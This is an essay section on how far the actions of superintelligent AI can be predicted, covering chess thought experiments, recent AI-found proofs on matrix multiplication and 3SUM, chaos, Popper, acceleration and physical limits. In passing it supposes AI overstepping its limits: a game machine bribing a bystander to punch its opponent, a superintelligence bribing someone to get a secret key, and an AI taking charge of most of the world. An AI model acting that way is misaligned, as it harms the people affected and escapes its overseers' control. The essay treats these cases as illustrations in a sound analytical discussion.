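A predictable result at the end of unpredictable steps does not prove intelligence. In *SEQ RERUN: Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, a reader pointed out that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will come up heads. He asked whether the coin was supposed to be an intelligent optimiser. The coin differs from the drive to the airport because the forecast of the total follows from the forecasts of the tosses. If each toss has an even chance of heads, the chance of getting between 4,900 and 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses is about 95%. If you treat each turn of the drive as an independent random choice between left, right and straight on, you get a car wandering around the city, which will probably not reach the airport before your flight leaves. You expect to arrive because you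 know something about the driver that your forecasts of the turns leave out.

A thought experiment about chess illustrates the same point. You play a series of games against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would have given Deep Blue in the same position. If you think there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will move its knight, RandomBlue moves its knight 30% of the time. So in any given position, you have the same expectations about each player's next move. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you have a good chance against RandomBlue.

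RandomBlue plays badly because you cannot tell which moves are bad. If 5% of your probability falls on serious blunders each turn, RandomBlue will get through 40 moves without a blunder in only about 13% of its games. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) used an earlier version of the experiment, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. Readers objected that if you are certain Kasparov would never make some terrible move, you will give it a probability of zero, so his randomised double will never make it either. This is correct, but it removes only the blunders you can recognise, and a weak player misses many.

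Another reader asked what would happen if Kasparov himself supplied the probabilities. The reader thought the resulting player would be extremely strong, and added that if Kasparov could solve chess completely, he would assign 100% to the right move every time and his double would play exactly as well as he did. The difference between a player and its randomised double therefore depends on how much the forecaster knows about the game.

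Oddly, identical forecasts of the moves can still go with different forecasts of the winner. Suppose a safe has four dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. Its owner knows the combination but you don't, so for her choice on each dial, you give every digit a probability of one tenth. You would make the same forecast for a machine that picks digits at random, but the machine has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the safe. You are sure the owner will open it because you believe her choices depend on the combination, which you can't see.

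One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested treating the chess case as a problem in which one side has information that the other lacks. But in chess nothing is hidden. You can see the rules and the position, which together determine which moves are good, but you lack the computing power to work out which ones they are. With unlimited computing power, you could follow every line of play to its end, and your beliefs about the moves would fix your beliefs about the result. You would also see which moves were good, and you would expect Deep Blue to choose them and RandomBlue, which now copied your improved forecasts, to do the same. The two forecasts of the winner would then agree. In practice nobody can do this calculation, so you rely on other evidence about the result, such as Deep Blue's past games.

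This explains why the same surprising move can be good or bad news. Suppose you give a pawn move a probability of 1% because it appears to lose a piece. If RandomBlue makes the move, it has probably picked a bad one at random, and you can expect to win sooner than you thought. If Deep Blue makes the move, the program has rated it above the one you considered best, so you have probably missed something and should become more pessimistic about your game.

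Suppose you don't know which of the two players you are facing and think each equally likely. The pawn move has a probability of 1% under either hypothesis, so your surprise at it leaves the odds at 1:1. You can find out which player it is only by working out what the move does or by waiting to see. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result, and its opening quotations include Yudkowsky's remark that the surprises of a creative mind differ in kind from random noise. But someone who cannot judge the moves may be unable to tell the two apart. An AI's baffling action is a sign of superior insight only if we already have good reason to think the AI is competent at the task.

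### When the result is predictable

To be confident about the airport, you must believe that your friend wants you to catch your flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get you there, and that the roads are open. More generally, we can predict the result an agent will bring about if we know its goal and it has enough competence in the domain and control over the outcome. Deep Blue's programmers didn't need to foresee any of its moves to know that its goal was to win. They had built it to look ahead through possible moves and replies, score the positions it reached and choose the move that led to the best score.

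A machine that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly has a known goal and all the competence the game allows, but it lacks control over the result because it can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. It would therefore be a mistake to predict that the more intelligent player will win, though a draw is quite a safe prediction. Vinge's Principle does not apply here either, because people can also play the game perfectly. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds the qualification that the machine must have no options beyond the board. If it could turn its own circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent in the face, the domain would no longer be so simple.

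An agent is cognitively uncontainable, in that entry's sense, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain as well as the observer. In Yudkowsky's 2015 summary of the idea, a novice cannot imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board, but he knows it won't knock the board over. An agent need not be smarter than us to be uncontainable. A program that searches among options people find hard to think about can surprise us even if it is worse than us overall.

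Chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts without some of its pieces, is a less tidy test than tic-tac-toe. Several posts listed in Gwern's *‘AI chess’ directory* discuss LeelaQueenOdds, one of the engines now designed to play this way. The engine has the same goal and competence as in an ordinary game, but less control over the result. A very strong engine without its queen will still beat a beginner, while a careful grandmaster with plenty of time should usually beat the engine. An engine left with only its king cannot give checkmate, however intelligent it is. The Elo formula can't predict results at odds, because players earned their ratings in games that began with equal armies. Anyone who uses chess to defend a scenario in which AI takes over the world therefore has to consider how equal the starting positions would be.

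It is harder to judge how much control an agent has when the agent knows things we don't. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but he would not recognise an unexplained sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. If he knew that the builder was competent and wanted a cool house, he could still correctly predict that the house would be cool. He would be wrong to conclude that the house must stay hot because none of the methods he could think of would cool it. Similarly, our failure to see how a superintelligence could achieve something doesn't show that it would fail. We need some other reason, such as a law of physics or, in chess, the rule about lone kings.

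We can predict little from an agent's competence unless we also know its goal. Suppose a program is rated 800 points above its opponent, but you don't know whether its owner has told it to win or to lose. If it can lose as reliably as it can win, and you think the two instructions equally likely, its expected score is ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.5. That is the same forecast you would make for a game between equals, even though you know one player is far better. Similarly, if an excellent driver hasn't told you where he is going, you can't predict the destination. You can still expect him to stop for fuel if the tank is nearly empty, since he needs fuel to get almost anywhere (writers on AI call this instrumental convergence).

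The strong unpredictability claim is most convincing here. We know Deep Blue's goal because people built it in, and we know its competence from its record. A superintelligence that nobody has built yet has no record, and its goal may be unclear even to its makers. This would be a good reason to doubt many forecasts, but it is different from the reason in the Deep Blue argument. The doubt comes from our ignorance of the machine's goals rather than from the difference in intelligence, so better knowledge of those goals would reduce it.

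### An exponent of 9/4

Recent work on matrix multiplication shows what people can predict under Vingean uncertainty and what those predictions leave out. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns each. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are smaller matrices, so the reduction repeats at every level, and the number of multiplications falls to about *n*^2.81.

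The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices can approach. It cannot be below 2, since the answer alone has *n*² entries. By 2025 researchers had lowered the best known exponent to 2.371339. The *Matrix Multiplication* entry in an online list of open problems, last checked on 10 August 2026, records that "the running conjecture is omega = 2", where omega is the exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that over the decades he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in this conjecture. He was sceptical because he had not seen a strong argument that the exponent was 2, though he had no strong argument that it was higher.

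On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its internal AI models that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, this exponent gives about a billion operations, compared with a hundred million for an exponent of 2 and a trillion for the usual method. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how the group Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked version of the proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs.

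In the summer, anyone who had followed the news could reasonably have expected AI to settle more major problems soon, because it was already solving well-known open ones. In May, OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reported an answer to Paul Erdős's question about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, most mathematicians had believed that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, but the model found some that do. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported results on problems ranging from sphere packing to group theory.

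It was much harder to say which problems the model would solve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. So the model was competent at mathematics in general, but nobody could have estimated its chances on a particular problem the way Elo ratings estimate a player's chances against a particular opponent. When OpenAI published a large collection of results in October, Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, listed 40 groups of them in theoretical computer science alone, including a method showing that the exponent is at most 9/4. Even then, Aaronson did not expect a proof that no method can reach 2, which had seemed to him not much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

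By late October there were ambiguous clues to the number. OpenAI's October method exploits the fact that two polynomials with *a* and *b* coefficients can be multiplied using only *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications, where the obvious method uses *ab*. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, reworked the proof and showed that no combination of its ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reached 9/4 by a more elementary route and supplied an explicit algorithm, which OpenAI's argument had not. Perhaps 9/4 was the true value. But researchers had earlier shown that broad versions of the previous leading method could not go below about 2.308, and a new method had just done so. A reasonable person could have expected another new method to go below 9/4.

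The AI did not choose the number 9/4 the way it would choose a chess move. The number was always a fact about multiplication, which people were wrong about or unsure of. If you had known only that a competent mathematician was going to settle the question, you could have predicted that the exponent would become known, but not what it would be. This is a serious limit on the method. Knowing an agent's goal lets us predict the result only in the terms we can use to state the goal, and those may leave out what we most want to know. "AI will find the best way to multiply matrices" was a good forecast for someone wondering whether mathematicians would still be working on the problem in 2030, but of little use to someone who wanted to know how fast computers would eventually be able to do it.

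The matrix result and the Erdős result attract attention because they went against expectation, so they don't show that AI's answers usually overturn what experts believe. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in the same month, turned out to be true, as most mathematicians had thought.

The proof's method was as hard to foresee as its result. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that it works by contradiction. If some method could beat 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than any such network can be. To complete this argument, the model had to prove how small the networks can be. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, that step answers a question about circuit size that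 had been open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed this, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out after publication.

In chess, moves matter only through their effect on the result. Elsewhere, the side effects of an agent's actions can matter as much as its goal, and knowing the goal helps us much less in predicting them. You can be sure that your friend will get you to the airport without knowing which streets he will take, but his route may matter more to the people who live along it than whether you catch your flight.

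## Is the Singularity harder to predict than any other future?

People failed to foresee the side effects of new technology long before anyone worried about superintelligence, so it is unclear how a Singularity would make the future harder to predict. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of smart contracts (agreements that software carries out), raised this objection in a 2011 blog post. If the Singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. He thought futurists had a bad record anyway, and he could not see what was new about one more unpredictable future.

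When readers disagreed, he asked whether they had envisioned Facebook or teenagers texting twenty years earlier, and how many people in the 1440s had imagined a society in which most people could read. He argued that changes of this size had happened repeatedly and that nobody had needed a special word for them.

Szabo is right that unpredictability alone does not single out the Singularity, but the stock market is unpredictable only in a limited way. If investors knew that a share would be worth 10% more tomorrow, they would buy it today and the price would rise today, so most of tomorrow's change has to be a surprise. Yet the market has many regular features, as the writer Gwern replied under the post. Shares gain value on average over long periods, and large swings are more common than a bell curve would suggest. From the market's long record, we can estimate roughly how often each kind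 of trading day occurs. Disagreement about global warming is similarly limited, since people debate a few degrees, not a million.

That record helps only while the process behind it continues, and we have no record of earlier Singularities. Gwern therefore thought our best guess was to treat the possibilities, from human extinction to a future much like the present with better phones, as equally likely. That conclusion is too strong, because equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and because there is other evidence. But Gwern had found a real difference. We know the usual range of share prices even though we cannot predict the next one, but we may not know the range of outcomes after a Singularity.

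Whether superintelligence makes prediction harder in practice depends on why predictions fail. Three common reasons are that people keep discovering things, small causes can have large effects, and things can change faster than forecasters can keep up.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, thought he could prove that history is unpredictable. His target was "historicism", his name for the belief that history follows laws from which we can foretell its course, as many Marxists held. The preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) contains the core of the argument:

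1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.

Antibiotics and nuclear weapons make the first premise hard to deny. It would hold even more strongly with superintelligence, because a mind that made discoveries faster than people do would produce more new knowledge that could change the course of history.

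Popper's reason for the second premise is that if we could predict what we will know later, we would already know it. Anyone who had predicted the equations of special relativity in 1900 would have discovered the theory five years before Einstein. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he offered one in *The Open Universe*, which did not come out until 1982. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. If so, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either, or fully foresee a history that depended on them.

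The proof applies only to a predictor's own results. A teacher can often predict what her pupils will know by the summer, because she knows it already. A superintelligence might be able to predict our discoveries in the same way, but we have no such advantage over a superintelligence.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition, because Popper counts as "future knowledge" only what we do not know now. The premise does not tell us how much future knowledge there will be or stop us from knowing other things about the future. The objection is correct, although the past gives us good reason to expect many discoveries that nobody anticipates. The same article mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television and what it would do without knowing how to make a set.

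People can also forecast how fast knowledge will grow without forecasting what it will contain. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall over a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

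Suppose AI can do a job today for $1,000. If the trend holds, the job should cost about $77 in a year and 46 cents in three years. You can make this forecast without knowing any of the tricks that will bring the price down, although those tricks are the sort of knowledge that Popper said we could not predict. Popper could accept the forecast because it depends on the trend holding, and he allowed that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

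The forecast is also imprecise. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Over three years, a 7-fold annual fall would make the job 343 times cheaper and a 19-fold fall would make it 6,859 times cheaper, a 20-fold difference. The decline also slows after a model first reaches a given level of performance, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye leave open whether the overall trend will continue. Their figures cover only scores that some model has already reached, so they don't show when AI will first do something new.

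Popper warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. *The same old historicism, now on AI* makes the same complaint about the "exponential laws" in many Singularity forecasts. Alexander Chislenko, one of the commenters in 1998, illustrated the problem by describing how he and his son once calculated when the boy would be as big as an average giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Chislenko added that futurists had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computers, moving on each time a curve flattened.

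A Singularity would change the conditions behind the cost trend, since AI would take over the research that now produces it. Progress might then speed up or soon reach a physical limit, and we cannot tell which from past prices. Forecasting rates is therefore a good answer to Popper for the next few years, but least reliable at the transition.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A future can be unpredictable even if nobody discovers anything. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a simplified pinball table with three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, at the corners of a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The table is level and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. School geometry is enough to describe the ball's motion, and the aim is to keep it bouncing among the disks.

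Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and the difference is at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles the difference. After crossing a gap of length *L* to the next disk, the balls are therefore at least 2*dL*/*R* apart. With *L* = 5 and *R* = 2, each bounce multiplies the distance by at least 5, and after *N* bounces

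*d*ₙ ≥ 5ᴺ × *d*₀,

where *d*₀ is the distance at the start and *d*ₙ the distance after those *N* bounces.

Now let *d*₀ be the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Since 5¹² is about 244 million, an error of this size grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. Fixing the ball's starting position more exactly doesn't get round this, because in quantum mechanics it makes the ball's velocity less certain, and the prediction fails after a similar number of bounces.

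Better instruments help surprisingly little. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre lets you predict its path for three or four bounces. A camera 1,000 times more precise adds only about four more, because four bounces multiply the error by 625. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports the same pattern for a simple equation that produces each number by squaring the previous one and then subtracting 1.9. When the starting value was a million times more accurate, predictions stayed good for 74 steps instead of 49.

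Systems that magnify small errors like this are called chaotic, and the weather is the best-known example. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites researchers who put the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, whatever data the forecaster has. A superintelligence might therefore add five or six days to our forecasts, but it could not predict whether it will rain on a particular day months ahead.

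This counts against the idea that a superintelligence would foresee everything, but *Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes further and concludes that such machines may be only marginally better than people at prediction and planning. Its own examples suggest that even a marginal advantage can have large effects. A machine that foresees share prices five seconds before its rivals can dominate trading, and a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of games. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what such a machine could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

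In most cases, superintelligence should not make chaos a bigger problem for our forecasts. The weather, for example, would be no more chaotic than before. Superintelligence might even make some things easier to predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it safely, so the ball spends little time in the chaotic part of the table. A reader in the online discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way. You can forecast the temperature three weeks ahead in a room with a good thermostat, though not outdoors. A capable agent that wanted a stable result could do the same on a larger scale.

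Small causes could matter more after a Singularity than in other futures if the first superintelligence took charge of most of the world. Its goals would then have enormous effects, and those goals might depend on minor accidents in how people trained it. People have always faced a similar problem with kings and generals, but such rulers eventually die or are defeated, whereas a machine that kept its goals and its power could make the effects of an early accident permanent.

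### Ten years of progress in one

The effect of speed is easier to calculate. Suppose a forecaster can see ten years ahead at today's pace of progress. If progress runs ten times faster, ten years' worth of it takes one year, so the forecaster can see only one year ahead. Some chief executives of AI companies predict a century's worth of progress within a few years. If that means five years, the pace is 20 times today's and the forecaster can see only six months ahead.

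The view gets shorter before progress reaches top speed, because a forecaster looking ahead has to allow for the acceleration to come. Suppose the pace doubles every year. Over the next *t* years the world then gets through (2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2 years' worth of progress at today's rate. This reaches ten after about three years, so someone with a ten-year view at a steady pace sees only three years ahead. For the same forecaster later on, the figures are:

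| Years from now | Pace compared with today | How far ahead the forecaster sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9 years |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 years |

If ten years' worth of progress takes six months, a forecaster who can foresee that much progress can see only six months ahead. The progress itself is no harder to predict, but people make many of their decisions by the calendar. Training a doctor takes about a decade, and a young worker's pension has to last until the 2080s or later. With a view of six months, nobody can say whether doctors will still be needed when the training ends. Forecasts that do not depend on technology reach as far ahead as before. Astronomers will still know the dates of eclipses centuries ahead, unless someone changes the Moon's orbit.

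The calculation assumes that the whole world speeds up together. Max More, a philosopher who also commented on Vinge's concept in 1998, doubted this. He argued that even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose, because they had to reorganise their work first. He thought a computer scientist would find it easier than an economist to imagine a superintelligence transforming the world overnight. He expected a "Surge" rather than a Singularity, with continuous effects on the world even if superintelligence arrived suddenly.

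A simple calculation shows how bottlenecks support his view. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for research and eight for trials and approval. If AI does the research 1,000 times faster, the research takes about eighteen hours, but the trials and approval still take eight years. Medicine then advances only 1.25 times as fast, and a forecast that used to reach ten years ahead now reaches eight.

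Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar case using evidence from the past few years. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by AI's abilities. They also use the example of clinical trials, and they criticise people who stop there without asking whether drug testing can become faster. In the example above, if regulators found a safe way to cut eight years of trials to two, drugs would arrive five times as fast and the forecaster could see only two years ahead. The bottleneck keeps our forecasts reliable only until someone removes it, and superintelligence would give people the means and a strong reason to try.

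Another weak point in More's argument is that superintelligences might not stay few for long. He thought that one or a few would make little difference to the world's overall development, while large numbers could speed it up more. If a superintelligent system cost $1 million a day to run, and its cost fell at the rate that Roodman and Bye found, the same performance would cost about $455 a day three years later.

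These delays also vary in length. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider the delays within AI development. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting better chips into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. They conclude that an extremely sudden change is unlikely, but they also put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, if regulation and other human obstacles don't get in the way. Mathematics has even less to slow it down, since a proof needs no factory or clinical trial. So we should expect how far ahead forecasters can see to shrink much more in mathematics and software than in medicine or housing.

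Slow change can still be unpredictable. *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that first set out the bottleneck argument, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later had to explain, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Mass literacy took centuries to spread after the 1440s, which would have given people plenty of time to adjust their forecasts, but that slowness would not have helped a reader in 1440 foresee what was coming. More's continuity gives us time to notice that a forecast is failing and to make another.

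### A wall or a fog

Vinge described the limit of foresight as a wall. Hanson answered in 1998 that he saw no sharp horizon: "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual." He accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat. The difference matters for planning because trying to see past a wall is wasted effort, while trying harder to see through a fog may help a little.

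Most of the evidence suggests that the future becomes harder to predict gradually, not all at once. Forecasts of a pinball's path fail after 12 bounces, forecasts of the weather after about two weeks, and forecasts of the price of AI after a few years. Neither chaos nor the growth of knowledge gives any reason to expect all forecasts to fail at the same moment. An extremely fast intelligence explosion might come close to causing that, since it could change many of the conditions behind our forecasts within weeks.

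Even if a Singularity would suddenly make our forecasts worthless, our confidence in them should fall gradually the further ahead we look, because we don't know the date. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance each year of such a Singularity. The chance that a forecast is still useful is then 90% after one year, 59% after five (0.9⁵), 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. Vinge could therefore be right that the change would be abrupt, and Hanson could still be right that our ability to predict fades gradually.

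More discoveries, faster change and greater uncertainty are all differences of degree, though large ones. Szabo's comparison with the stock market misses what may be a difference in kind. Until now, even when people couldn't predict inventions, they knew roughly what inventors wanted, because inventors were people. Someone in 1900 could guess that her grandchildren would enjoy watching distant events from home, and so imagine television without knowing any electronics. Knowing what people want might not help us predict the inventions of machines with goals unlike ours.

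Damien Sullivan suggested a partial precedent in 1998, when he compared the Singularity to isolated hunter-gatherers meeting an industrial society. Strangers with knowledge the hunter-gatherers lacked were deciding their future. But the strangers wanted land, food and gold, and the hunter-gatherers at least knew what it was to want land and food. A superintelligence might want something that no person has ever wanted. If its makers manage to give it goals that people can recognise, human motives will still help us predict what happens, and the future will be strange mainly because it comes so fast.

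## What can be predicted about a world with superintelligence?

Even a superintelligence with goals that no person shares would have to obey the laws of physics, so forecasters can start there. Writers have also proposed starting from competition among superintelligences, the goals their makers give them, or the means needed to achieve almost any goal. These methods predict different things and fail for different reasons.

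### What no machine can do

Michael Nielsen complained in 1998 that people gave up on prediction too easily. They would assert that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, and conclude that prediction is pointless. He called this the Defeatist Hypothesis. He replied that even if the assertion is true, it leaves a great deal to do, because we don't understand very well what the laws of physics allow. People can work on that question now without knowing what future technology will look like.

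One of his examples is Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has seen this happen, and there are good theoretical reasons to doubt it, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible for any mind. Light takes at least three minutes to get from Earth to Mars and about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune. A superintelligence spread across the solar system would therefore take hours to consult all its parts, and to think quickly it would have to keep the parts that work together close to each other.

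Another example is from 1982, when two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy unknown quantum states. Any two states have an overlap, *s*, which is 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart and 1 if they are identical. In quantum mechanics, an isolated process cannot change this overlap. But a copier would turn each state into two copies of itself, which would change the overlap from *s* to *s*². These are equal only if *s* is 0 or 1, so the copier must fail for states that are similar but not identical.

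Physicists had known all the facts in this proof since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that even with a complete theory of physics, we might be far from knowing what it rules out. The proof also means that two people can detect an eavesdropper when they send each other a secret key encoded in single particles of light, because she can't copy the particles and will disturb them. A superintelligent eavesdropper would have the same problem, but it might get the key another way, such as by bribing one of the two people.

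Nielsen's third kind of limit comes from computer science. He wrote that Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a network of simple logical switches from a compressed description of it, had been proved too hard for any computer to solve efficiently, even a quantum one. A description of about 100 bits can specify a network of 2¹⁰⁰ switches, or about 10³⁰. Nielsen overstated the result, because the proof excludes efficient methods that follow fixed rules, and in 1998 nobody had excluded efficient methods that make random choices, as quantum computers can. He also gave a better example, the classification of topological spaces. In 1958 Andrey Markov proved that no program can determine, for every pair of four-dimensional shapes, whether the two are the same apart from stretching and bending. Quantum computers can't do this either, because an ordinary computer can simulate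 them, however slowly.

These theorems rule out methods that always work, but a superintelligence may only need one that usually works. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess extended to boards of any size, the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. Deep Blue did not need perfect play to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the theorem was no guarantee that people would stay ahead of computers at chess.

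Vinge once suggested that after the Singularity, people might be able to attain any goal they could state, as long as success could be measured objectively. He later agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody can attain, but he still thought extreme successes were possible.

### A limit that turned out to be a guess

Most of the limits that computer scientists rely on are conjectures. Two of the best known concern simple problems. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, the task is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³. After decades of work failed to lower either exponent, researchers hypothesized that nobody ever would, and they used this to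 argue that many other problems were hard too.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm, which they then simplified and strengthened.

For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the work by less than 2%, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the work fell by half. Even these figures ignore constant factors, which are enormous. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small. A forecaster in 2025 might well have listed "no machine will lower the exponent of 3SUM" among the safe predictions about superintelligence, yet a much weaker machine lowered the exponent within about a year.

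Earlier work had shown how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in networks, which amounts to finding certain entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. One could compute the whole product and discard most of it, or compute each wanted entry separately, but neither was fast enough. Claude's algorithm starts computing the whole product with a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly splits the job into smaller ones, but it skips any branch that contributes nothing to the wanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with different formulas, without success. The facts needed to get past the earlier limit had been available for decades, just as the facts that imply a limit on copying quantum states were available for decades before anyone noticed that limit.

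Researchers had proved that any method for solving 3SUM that only tests the signs of sums involving at most three of the numbers must make about *n*² tests. That theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the new algorithm, which scrambles the numbers and multiplies matrices. So before using a proved limit to predict what a superintelligence can't do, we have to check which methods the proof covers.

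Predictions that depend on the same conjecture also tend to fail together. Dozens of other problems were equivalent to these two, which researchers had taken as evidence that all of them were hard. Because of those equivalences, all of them now have faster methods. Some further problems, such as deciding whether three of *n* points in a plane lie on one line, still have no faster method, but the main reason to think none exists is gone.

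Other conjectures have survived, including one that says finding settings for *n* on-off variables that satisfy a list of conditions takes about 2ⁿ steps in the worst case. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that researchers had long known surprisingly fast solutions to 3SUM and shortest paths in certain idealised models, including one that counts only comparisons as steps. Nobody has found anything similar for the problem with on-off variables. That is a fair reason to trust this conjecture more, but people may have missed such a solution, and AI systems are now searching too.

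### A society worked out from economics

We can't work out from these limits how anybody would live. Nielsen wasn't sure we could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, since they are hard to forecast even today. Hanson was more hopeful. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes the cities, jobs, families and manners of a world in which most workers are uploaded human brains, which he calls emulations or "ems".

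To make an em, somebody scans a particular person's brain in fine detail and runs a model of its cells on a computer. Nobody has to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson assumes that the result behaves much as that person would, so what we know about human psychology still applies. He also assumes strong competition and little regulation, so that he can use ordinary supply and demand. The central part of his argument runs as follows:

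1. Copying an em costs very little, so after the first em with a given skill, hardware is the only limit on how many workers have it.
2. If an em earns more than its hardware costs to run, somebody can make a profit by running another copy.
3. Each extra copy pushes wages down, until they are close to the cost of the hardware.
4. Employers want copies of the best workers, so most ems descend from a few hundred unusually productive people.

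Suppose hardware for one em (an emulated human brain) costs $1 an hour and a good lawyer earns $200. Firms will keep adding copies of good lawyers until another one brings in only about $1 an hour. Ordinary people can't compete at that wage and have to live on their investments or on charity. The economy grows very fast, because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. Hanson estimates that it would double every month or so.

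He derives some details by combining economics with physics. He expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a month would feel like 83 years. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so an em who sent a question that far would wait what felt like more than two minutes for the answer. He therefore expects ems who work together to crowd into a few dense cities.

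Physics also limits how long the growth could last. People now use energy at a rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, while the Earth receives about 170,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every month along with the economy, it would equal that sunlight in about 13 months. Hanson thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two by the calendar, and he doesn't try to predict what comes afterwards.

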